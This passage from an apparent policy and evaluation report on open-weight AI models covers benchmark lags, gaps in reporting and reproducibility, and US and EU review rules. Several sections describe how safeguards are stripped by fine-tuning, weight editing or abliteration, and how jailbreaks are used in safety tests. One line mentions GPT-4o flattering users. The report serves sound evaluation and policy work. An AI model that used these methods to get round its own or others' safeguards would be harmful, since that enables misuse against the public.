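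The people who run WeirdML have since done a broader study, *How far behind are open models?*, using 17 benchmarks. Nine have public questions and eight are private. In the study, open-weight models are about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both sets, the lag was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since.

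The researchers divided each benchmark into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measured the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The study has about 110 such measurements. All of them are for thresholds that open-weight models have already reached, so the average doesn't predict when open-weight models will match today's best closed ones.

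Not every benchmark tests every model, which can make a lag look too long or too short. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether an untested model would probably have reached a threshold first, and rejected the measurement if so. They overruled some of these judgements, always to accept a measurement Opus had rejected. They published the data, code and reasons, so someone who disagrees with a decision can recalculate the result.

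### Is contamination the cause?

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, raises scores on public tests more than on private ones. If open-weight developers filter their data less carefully, or train more heavily for public tests, their models will seem closer to the frontier than they are. The forum study suggests some combination of the two, but several other causes could produce the same pattern.

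| Possible cause | How it could produce the pattern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different subjects | The private tests may cover skills in which open-weight models are weaker | All three benchmarks in the study's reasoning category, which has the largest lag, are private |
| Poor hosting | Testers send private questions to outside hosts, whose copies of open-weight models may perform worse | Smyth and colleagues found that results can vary between hosts |
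| Closed developers' access to "private" tests | Access could raise the scores of closed models | OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has most of its problems; ARC's puzzles pass through closed developers' own services during testing |
| Self-reported scores | Developers may choose settings that favour their own models on public tests | On one public benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, every open-weight score that set a lag was self-reported |

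Restricting the comparison to the most reliable scores would remove only some of these problems. The study rates six benchmarks as cleanly run by a single independent evaluator. The three public ones test mathematics and graduate-level science, while the three private ones are WeirdML, METR's time horizons and SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning. A longer lag on the private benchmarks could therefore reflect the difference in subject as easily as contamination.

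*Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a newer test, found that closed models were more accurate than open-weight models that match them on established benchmarks. This suggests that established benchmarks overstate the abilities of open-weight models, but it doesn't show that those models were trained on the benchmark questions themselves. Training on similar tasks in the environments that Lambert describes could have the same effect. The size of the gap also depends on the type of question. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, got about 70% on text questions and 48% on those with images, so part of the gap may come from weaker image understanding.

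A fairer test would be to write new questions on the same subjects and at the same difficulty as a public benchmark, then run both sets on the same hosts. If open-weight models' scores fell much more than closed models' scores on the new questions, the likely reason would be contamination or narrow preparation for the benchmark. If both fell equally, the private benchmarks' subjects or the hosting would more likely be the cause. Until someone runs this test, contamination plausibly explains part of the four-month difference, but we can't say how much. The eight-to-ten-month figure may also be too high, because the hosting problem and closed developers' access would both inflate it. But the study's researchers suspect that the lag on real work is probably longer than on any benchmark, though they call this speculation.

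### What developers and outsiders report about social effects

Most leaderboards measure ability, so they provide little information about a model's biases or energy use. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. It scored each for detail on seven subjects, from zero for no evaluation to three for a well-documented one. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party work.

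That comparison makes developers look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for each subject, so a paper on bias was very likely to contain a detailed evaluation of bias, but they scored each developer's report on all seven subjects, including those it never mentioned. They also judged how fully a source described its evaluation, not whether the evaluation was sound. The scores are better evidence of which subjects developers neglect than of the quality of third-party tests.

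| Subject | What developers report | What outsiders can add |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | The most consistently reported subject | Detailed tests of published models |
| Bias and stereotypes | Less than before; Meta gave detailed results for its early Llama models but only vague mentions for its latest | Detailed tests, often more thorough than the developer's |
| Unequal performance between groups of people | Uneven | Detailed tests, mostly of popular models |
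| Energy use and emissions | Much less since late 2023 | Estimates, which need the developer's data on computing |
| Privacy | Little, partly because reliable methods are lacking | Tests for memorised personal data |
| Financial cost | Sparse | Little without the developer's accounts |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | Mentioned in about 8% of reports | Almost nothing without disclosure |

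Publishing a model's weights doesn't make its developer more open about these subjects, and nobody can tell from the weights how much a company paid its data labellers. On the same scale, Meta averaged 1.18 and DeepSeek 0.77, but Z.ai averaged 0.29, below the closed developer Anthropic at 0.51.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One said that developers often run evaluations only if they support product adoption, affect business results or satisfy a regulation. Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental effects because they didn't want to look bad. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the accounts are consistent with the decline in energy reporting, since developers had been able to publish such figures a few years earlier.

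### How often a result can be repeated

A model's score can change with its host, prompt and other settings, so repeating a test requires a record of them. EvalEval, a coalition of researchers who study AI testing, has gathered published results to see how often such records exist. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

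Maximum output length was the setting missing most often, absent from 95.6% of the combinations, followed by temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, at 93.9%. Tests of agents included no record of the plan or limits under which the agents worked. Where a developer and a third party had both reported the same model on the same benchmark, developers' entries included an average of 0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for third parties. EvalEval's data collection may have missed some details that are in developers' reports, but a reader comparing scores would still have to find them.

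EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards* website covers a larger set of 134,652 combinations and gives a lower figure, with 78% lacking at least one setting. The two figures come from different collections, so the difference doesn't show that reporting has improved. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that model providers named the platform that served their model just 2% of the time. This is a serious omission for open-weight models, which often have several hosts.

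Few evaluators check each other's scores. In the paper's data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Among 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same scoring method, just over half contained scores that differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of that is random variation, which the threshold does not account for, but it is still a good reason not to rely on small differences between scores from different sources.

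Academic papers have similar weaknesses, and peer review evidently doesn't guarantee that another group could rerun the work. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) audited 55 papers on systems built from language models and found that 75% reported no controls for randomness and 61% provided no record of the intermediate steps.

Open weights make evaluations easier to repeat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that evaluators can return to the same version of an open-weight model. Small groups also don't have to build everything themselves, because they can use shared software such as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which tests open-weight models with and without attempts to defeat their safeguards. The remaining work is mostly record-keeping. An evaluator who publishes the exact weights, host, settings and raw answers gives others most of what they need to repeat the test.

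### Uneven coverage and no duty to continue

Independent groups can study uses and languages that matter little to developers' sales. *TukaBench* (2026) tests whether people can get around models' safeguards in African languages, using requests that fit local cultures. It covers six open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2, alongside closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A ministry or clinic that plans to run one of these models in an African language can learn little from English refusal tests about how safe the model will be.

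Independent evaluation depends on what researchers find interesting and can afford to study. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found that third parties mostly study popular models from the United States, followed by those from China. Less prominent models get much less attention, even though a small open-weight model may be the only one a school or local government can afford to run.

No one is obliged to keep a benchmark going. The forum study uses METR's time horizons as one of its eight private benchmarks, but METR last added an open-weight model in November 2025. Any newer measurements of open-weight models will have to come from the other seven, and WeirdML and SimpleBench each depend on a small team's willingness to keep testing new models.

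## Testing for changes made after release

METR, CAISI and most academic groups test an open-weight model as its developer published it. Many people run something different, such as a copy with refusals removed, a version trained further for new tasks, or the original weights connected to tools the evaluator never tried. A test of the released model can't show what these derivatives can do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Stephen Casper and 21 co-authors, concludes that evaluators can't assess the practical risks without testing for "tampering", its term for changes to a model's weights or internal workings.

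### How a released model changes

Removing safeguards mainly affects which requests a model refuses, while fine-tuning can also add to its capabilities. New tools or a new host do not change the weights, but they do change what information the model receives, what actions it can take and which filters apply.

| Change | What an earlier test still shows | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | Roughly what the model knows, if refusals did not lower its scores | How often it now gives harmful help, and how good that help is |
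| Skills added by fine-tuning | The ability the new training started from | The new skill, and any side effects on refusals or other abilities |
| New tools or hosting | How the same weights behave in the tested set-up | The whole system, including its tools, instructions and filters |

Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can unintentionally change its other behavior. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on harmless medical notes may weaken the model's refusals. If the hospital then publishes its version, later users get the weaker safeguards too.

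If a model scores higher after further training, it could have learned something or only stopped refusing. An evaluator can measure these effects separately, as OpenAI did when it trained away gpt-oss's refusals before training the model in biology and hacking.

Tools can make up for knowledge that a model lacks. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew little about biological threats because its developers had filtered its training data. It could still answer questions about them when testers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A low score on a test without sources is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would perform with a search engine. Filtering might still help, because people who know a field are better at searching for answers in it, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

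### The safety gap before and after removal

Researchers at FAR.AI, one of the organisations that tested Inkling, published *The Safety Gap Toolkit* in July 2025. The software removes a model's safeguards and runs the same tests on the original and altered versions. The researchers wanted to compare each version's *effective dangerous capability*, its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. They estimate this as:

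effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the altered version's result minus the original's.

The toolkit measures compliance with 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Another AI model classifies each response as helping or refusing. The toolkit measures accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. The software selects the option to which the tested model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even if the model would have refused.

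The researchers tested five Llama 3 models from Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They used two general approaches to removing safeguards: training the models further and editing the weights directly to suppress refusals. The table gives the Llama results for biology.

| Measure | Original models | Safeguards removed |
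|---|---|---|
| Compliance with dangerous requests | Usually under 5% | Up to 95% |
| Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions | About 55% for the smallest model, 85% for the largest | About the same |
| Effective dangerous capability | Under 0.05 for most | Higher, and rising with model size |
| Quality of answers to harmless trivia questions | Used as the baseline | Typically 10 to 30 percentage points lower after further training; about the same after direct suppression |

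The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception because it complied with dangerous requests much more often than the others even before the researchers altered it.

Suppose removing safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% without affecting accuracy. For a model with 85% accuracy, compliance multiplied by accuracy would rise from about 0.04 to 0.81, a safety gap of about 0.77. For a model with 55% accuracy, it would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.5. The two models look almost equally safe before the safeguards are removed. This is the toolkit's most useful result, because it shows that testing only the original models can hide the growing danger of larger ones. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

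The formula measures danger only loosely. It assumes that a model answers harmful questions as accurately as harmless ones, which the researchers acknowledge could overstate the risk. A model that never refused and picked at random from four options would score 0.25. Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a model could guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work. The change in compliance is much firmer evidence that these models' refusals gave little protection once someone had the weights.

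### Newer models and stronger safeguards

FAR.AI's figures don't apply directly to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are newer and were trained differently. On a server with eight high-end graphics processors, the toolkit could remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about ten times that many. Even the largest Llama model needed separate software and a compressed copy, and the researchers could not try direct suppression on it.

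OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, published a month after the toolkit, had a similar result. Researchers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Some train a model against simulated attacks, or train it so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its other abilities. Others protect the parts of the model most involved in safety, or change how it learns to refuse. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can still defeat such defences.

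Casper and colleagues found that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other people attack them. Part of this difference comes from the units, because one step can use several examples, and 300 steps of 16 examples each would use 4,800. The comparison is still a good reason to have outsiders test a defence, since its inventors may not try the attack that breaks it.

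Filtering the training data looks more promising. UK AISI worked with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford on a model trained on data with harmful material removed. UK AISI reports that filtering can be over ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering also seems to work better when it removes material from a whole area of science than when it targets a niche topic or an attitude such as toxicity. This may partly explain why OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss seemed to achieve so little, but developers rarely publish enough detail to compare their filters.

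Network defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so it is still unclear whether filtering can limit a model's hacking ability. This uncertainty applies to Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A tenfold improvement may also matter less than it sounds. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, the main obstacle would be finding suitable training data, and nobody yet knows how much that would slow an attacker.

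### Why prompt-based results are a lower bound

CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards removed, so it calls its safeguard results "a lower bound" on how easily someone could misuse the model.

For its hacking requests, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. The result is a minimum for how often someone could get harmful help. If the best jailbreak worked on 20% of requests, a better prompt or a change to the weights might work on many more. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) makes the same point about any test that only sends requests and reads replies, and recommends adding tests in which the evaluator tampers with the model.

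CAISI's results suggest that testing with jailbreak prompts could understate the quality of the harmful answers an altered model can give, as well as their number. When GLM-5.2 received malicious hacking requests, the most effective jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But changing the weights of FAR.AI's Llama models to suppress refusals barely affected the quality of their harmless answers. If GLM-5.2 responds similarly, an altered copy could refuse less often than a jailbroken one and give an attacker more useful answers.

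The size of this problem depends on the subject. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks, so removing its refusals would probably change little on those tasks, though further training might still improve its skill at them. The effect in biology is less certain because CAISI graded how often the model complied with sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The results don't show how much accurate help either the original or an altered copy could provide.

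CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it could have altered a copy and compared it with the original. It could have published the scores without releasing the altered weights or the sensitive questions. The result would still be a minimum, since another attacker might do better, but it would be much closer to the worst case than a result from prompts alone.

### RAND's review of 37 model families

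In a May 2026 paper for RAND, a US research organisation, Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four standards for *proportional evaluation* (PE1 to PE4). Of the 37 model families they reviewed, only one met all four standards and most met none. These totals come from RAND's public summary, which does not define the standards or name the family that met all four.

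The result is good evidence that evaluations designed for open-weight models are not common practice, and reclassifying a few borderline model families would not change that. The result is weaker evidence about which tests developers ran, since a company can test a model without publishing anything.

FAR.AI looked at what developers had disclosed about safety testing for earlier releases. Meta said it had evaluated Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither the methods nor the results. Alibaba published a short safety evaluation of Qwen 2.5, covering crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. FAR.AI knew of no attempt by Meta or Alibaba to defeat their own models' safeguards, though either company may have tested this privately.

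Companies have some good reasons to keep details private. FAR.AI itself withheld answers to its dangerous questions because they could help an attacker. But safety concerns don't justify saying nothing, because a developer can describe the kind of attacker it simulated, how much computing power it used and what it concluded without publishing hazardous material. Even a good test, if unpublished, gives a hospital or government no basis for trusting the model.

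A model family that met none of RAND's standards isn't necessarily dangerous, because a very small model may have little dangerous skill to bring out. A developer can also document its tests well and find that its model is dangerous. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting a model's ability, its behaviour under attack and its developer's disclosures separately; a review of published practice measures the disclosures.

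Similarly, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling are another example. Casper and colleagues' count is based on a single criterion, so it can't be used to identify which family met all four of RAND's. Casper also co-wrote the RAND paper, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

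Asking the companies behind the 37 families for their records, confidentially if necessary, would be the best way to find out whether developers are failing to test or failing to publish the results. Outsiders could also run some of the missing tests on the published weights. If most altered models turned out to have little dangerous ability, the missing evaluations would be less worrying.

Cost also limits which tests a developer can run. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) considers proportionality as a problem for regulators, who want to manage risks without holding back innovation. A university publishing a small model could afford to compare the model's refusals before and after tampering, but not to run a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. FAR.AI found that the safety gap grows with model size, which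 supports asking for more extensive tests of larger models.

### Who could retest derivatives, and when

No one can see every derivative, because anyone can alter a model privately and never share it. Platforms such as Hugging Face have the best view of public derivatives because they can see which versions people upload and download. They can also label or remove versions that break their rules, but according to Casper and colleagues, they already struggle to identify these reliably. The roughly 7,000 versions without safeguards that Casper counted are easy to find because their makers advertise that the safeguards are missing, but a harmful derivative with an innocent description would be harder to spot.

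Hosting companies could test a derivative before offering it to customers. Government institutes and academic groups can download and test any public version, and the institutes can use private test questions. The original developer knows the model best but has no control over other people's copies and little commercial reason to keep testing them.

All of these groups first need to know which model a derivative came from, and researchers are working on three ways to find out:

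- **Watermarks** identify a model through a distinctive pattern in its weights or an unusual behaviour that its developer trained into it. Making a watermark hard to remove can also make it easier to notice.
- **Heritage inference** compares the weights of different models to reconstruct a family tree. Statistical tests can also show whether two models had independent training.
- **Proof of training** uses cryptography to create a record of how someone trained a model. It could help honest developers show what they did, but it depends on their cooperation.

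Heritage inference requires the weights, so it can't identify a private copy. A behavioural watermark could in principle identify a model through a hosted service, since a tester might only need to send the right request.

Evaluators cannot test every version of a model, even among the public ones. An attacker can vary the training data, the method, the learning rate (how much each step changes the weights) and the number of steps. Combining ten datasets, four methods, five learning rates and five training lengths would produce 1,000 versions of a single model. Merging adds more, because 100 compatible versions can form 4,950 pairs, and each pair can be merged in different proportions. Safeguards can withstand some of these changes but fail against others.

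Broad but shallow testing is more practical. *aiXamine* ran more than 5,000 examinations on 121 models, or about 41 each. At that rate, testing 7,000 derivatives would take nearly 290,000 examinations. The *aiXamine* tests also involve only sending prompts and reading the answers. Tampering with every model would add training to each examination.

Evaluators will therefore have to choose which modified versions to test. If one copy of a model with its refusals removed answers nearly every harmful request, testing a hundred similar copies would reveal little more about willingness to comply. A version with extensive new training in virology would be worth testing separately even if few people used it. There is no standard procedure for these choices, but the following would be reasonable triggers for a test.

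| Trigger for a new test | Reason | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A derivative becomes widely used | Any fault would affect many people | Refusals, reliability and main uses |
| Its maker adds training in a dangerous field | Earlier ability scores may be too low | Skill in that field |
| A hospital, bank or other sensitive user connects it to new tools | The model can now act on private data or systems | The whole system, including resistance to hijacking |
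| Researchers publish a new way to defeat safeguards | Earlier tests did not include it | One representative copy of each major model |
| Someone uses a derivative to cause harm | The incident may reveal a missed ability | The version involved, if available, and close relatives |

Download counts alone are a poor basis for deciding when to test a modified version, because a single capable attacker could do serious harm with a version that nobody else uses. They are more useful when the aim is to find faults that affect ordinary users.

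Evaluators may find a problem in an open-weight model that no one can fix in every copy. In April 2025, outsiders found that OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm after an update, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same for every copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report had more than three million downloads a month.

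### Judging a release by what it adds

Supporters of open weights argue that a model's dangers matter only to the extent that its release makes things worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of AI risks, calls this marginal risk and defines it as how much releasing a model would raise or lower a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. The report describes a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right way to evaluate openness.

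The argument is strong. If an attacker can already download a model that is as dangerous as a new one and just as easy to alter, withholding the new model would not hinder the attacker, but it would deprive schools, companies and researchers of its benefits. Releasing it could even reduce risk if it helped defenders find weaknesses.

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* asks for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated risk", and warns that relying on a few closed models concentrates risk in them. NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, so it has a commercial interest in wider use of the models. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* also urges policymakers to manage risks based on evidence instead of treating open models as the problem. But evidence about marginal risk has to include tests of altered models, and RAND's review suggests that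 developers seldom publish such tests.

The way models are compared can also change whether an open-weight model seems to add risk. Suppose a closed model has 90% accuracy on dangerous questions but complies with only 5% of requests, while an altered open-weight model has 70% accuracy and complies with 95%. The open-weight model seems to add no risk if only accuracy is compared, but it scores about 0.67 on FAR.AI's measure, while the closed model scores about 0.05. A fair comparison would let the attacker try to jailbreak the closed model, which would raise its score, and would include altered versions of open-weight models that people can already download.

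General rankings can't establish marginal risk either, so it has to be assessed separately for each kind of harm. By Raschka's count, Amazon Ergo is further behind the closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro is. But Moonshot filtered hacking material out of Kimi's training data, and a generally weaker model without such filtering could still be more useful for hacking.

The most serious objection is that the baseline moves, so each release in a series can look harmless on its own, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that the time horizons of open-weight models double about every 3.9 months, though the figure is uncertain because METR has measured few such models. At that rate, a developer who published a model every month would extend the longest available horizon by only about 19% each time, but after a year the horizon would be more than eight times as long.

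Setting an absolute limit for each kind of harm would avoid this, because the limit would not change when a competitor published a stronger model. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers with stricter conditions for more advanced models, where some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. *Beyond the Binary* also supports investment in public preparedness, and openness where people can manage the risks responsibly.

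A developer could use both tests, asking what a model would add and whether its most dangerous altered version would exceed the limit. The results can conflict when equally dangerous models are already available, because withholding a model that exceeds the limit would then achieve little. In that case, governments would do better to strengthen defences against all such models, for example through the stricter screening of DNA orders that Özcan and colleagues recommend.

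## Which open-weight models the rules on review reach

Whether a rule on outside review covers a model usually depends on one or more of five things: whether its weights are open or closed, how capable it is, how much computing went into training it, how much money its developer earns, and where the developer does business.

All five are rough proxies for danger. Revenue and place of business are easy to check but have little to do with what a model can do. Capability is much more closely tied to danger, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. Training compute, the total number of calculations used in training, can be known before any testing, though often only by the developer.

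Outsiders can estimate training compute if the developer discloses enough. The usual method multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens it trains on. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 7.2 × 10^24 operations. That is just below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and far below New York's of 10^26.

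### The US framework for testing before release

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 setting up a voluntary programme for reviewing advanced models. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the programme relies on classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Developers work with the government to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and can then give officials and selected partners early access. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence.

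A draft of the order from May allowed the government up to 90 days to review a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, says the signed order allows up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners.

The order left the details to a separate framework, which officials presented to AI companies at a closed White House meeting on 4 August. The government did not publish the text, so outsiders know about it only from people who spoke to reporters. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models.

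Other reports of the same exemption differ in emphasis. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, focuses on Chinese models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for models made by US companies. A general exemption for open weights would cover both.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the criteria. A covered model reportedly has to be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. But a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The developer is supposed to submit a version as close to launch as possible. Officials would keep it in a high-security environment,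 log access in detail and limit access during the review, even for the developer's staff.

The exemption affects only testing before publication. CAISI's testing of models that are already public is separate from this programme and can continue as before.

### Arguments over the exemption

Supporters of open models have practical reasons to welcome the exemption. Nolan reports that it could help companies catch up with the leaders by reducing the regulatory obstacles they face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open-weight models benefit AI's long-term development and security. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support US open-source AI. He also argued that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times.

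The main objection to the exemption is that it spares the models that worry Washington most from review, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a rule because its closed models compete with cheap open ones, but weights can't be recalled once published, which is a good reason to test them beforehand.

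The exemption probably changes little for Chinese models. The programme is voluntary, and a Chinese company such as Moonshot would have little reason to send the NSA an unreleased model even if the programme covered open weights. A mandatory review could put more pressure on Chinese developers by making access to the US market depend on it, but it would not stop them from publishing weights abroad.

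American developers of open models have more to lose. Nolan found that some didn't know whether they could submit a model, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. A company could still arrange tests with CAISI directly, as several developers have done, but that might not give it the same standing with customers. Letting open-weight developers volunteer on the same terms would solve much of this problem without forcing anyone to take part.

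Secrecy makes these arguments harder to judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian control, said AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

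Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

### The September accord and the task force

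The administration's next step was an agreement with particular companies. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that takes up a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control:

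- Internal controls track a model's behaviour during training and deployment, including risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and fixes any problems.
- Outside auditors assess the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its scope depends on who signed it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a follow-up meeting on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to hold its first board committee meeting on the accord by then.

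Several of these companies have published open-weight models. Neither law firm describes an exception for such models, so the controls presumably apply while a signatory is training one. Once the weights are public, though, other people might run altered copies that no one monitors, even if an auditor finds no fault with the controls.

The list of signatories also leaves out many important open-weight developers. Amazon, which makes the leading US open model by Raschka's count, was not at the December meeting, and neither were Thinking Machines, Moonshot and Z.ai.

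In October, Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group has 120 days to report on subjects that include cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement on 4 October. The group's reported charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

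Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Clayton has said open-source models can serve good or "nefarious" purposes once developers release them. His remark suggests the group will consider open weights, but does not commit the group to testing them. None of the published accounts of the accord or the task force mentions a change to the August exemption.

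### The EU's exemption and its exception

The EU AI Act is more lenient towards open models, but most of that leniency does not extend to the most powerful ones. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

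A model qualifies for the open-source exemption if its licence lets people use, modify and share it freely, and its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The provider then doesn't have to supply the first two kinds of documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The provider still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The summary could help evaluators, who rarely get such information.

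Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model with published weights loses the EU exemption if its licence requires some commercial users to obtain separate permission. In its November report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Models released under these licences would probably lose the exemption.

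The exemption also does not apply to a model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, although the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

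The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. An open-weight model that trails the leading closed models by six months might not meet this capability test, even if it can do everything that worried regulators six months earlier. The compute threshold is more likely to include such a model because the threshold doesn't change when a competitor releases a stronger one.

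The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test their systemic-risk models and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. Under the two main exceptions, a signatory can skip the outside tests for a particular risk if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. The first exception resembles the marginal-risk argument for open releases, and it has a similar weakness if the reference model was closed and the new one is open to modification.

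Signatories of the Code also agree to give outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights counts as one way to provide access. Open-weight developers can therefore meet this part of the Code easily, but evaluators may have to remove the safeguards themselves. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

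These rules don't cover most derivatives. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model that took 7.2 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would be 2.4 × 10^24. Abliteration, which strips out a model's refusals, uses a tiny fraction of that, so someone who publishes an abliterated model would not normally have to evaluate it under these provisions.

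The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's information is insufficient or there are signs of systemic risk. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but withdrawing an open-weight model would leave existing copies in use.

### State laws and the revenue test

Illinois's audit law for large AI developers has a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue whose models used more than 10^26 operations in training. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but the law doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor.

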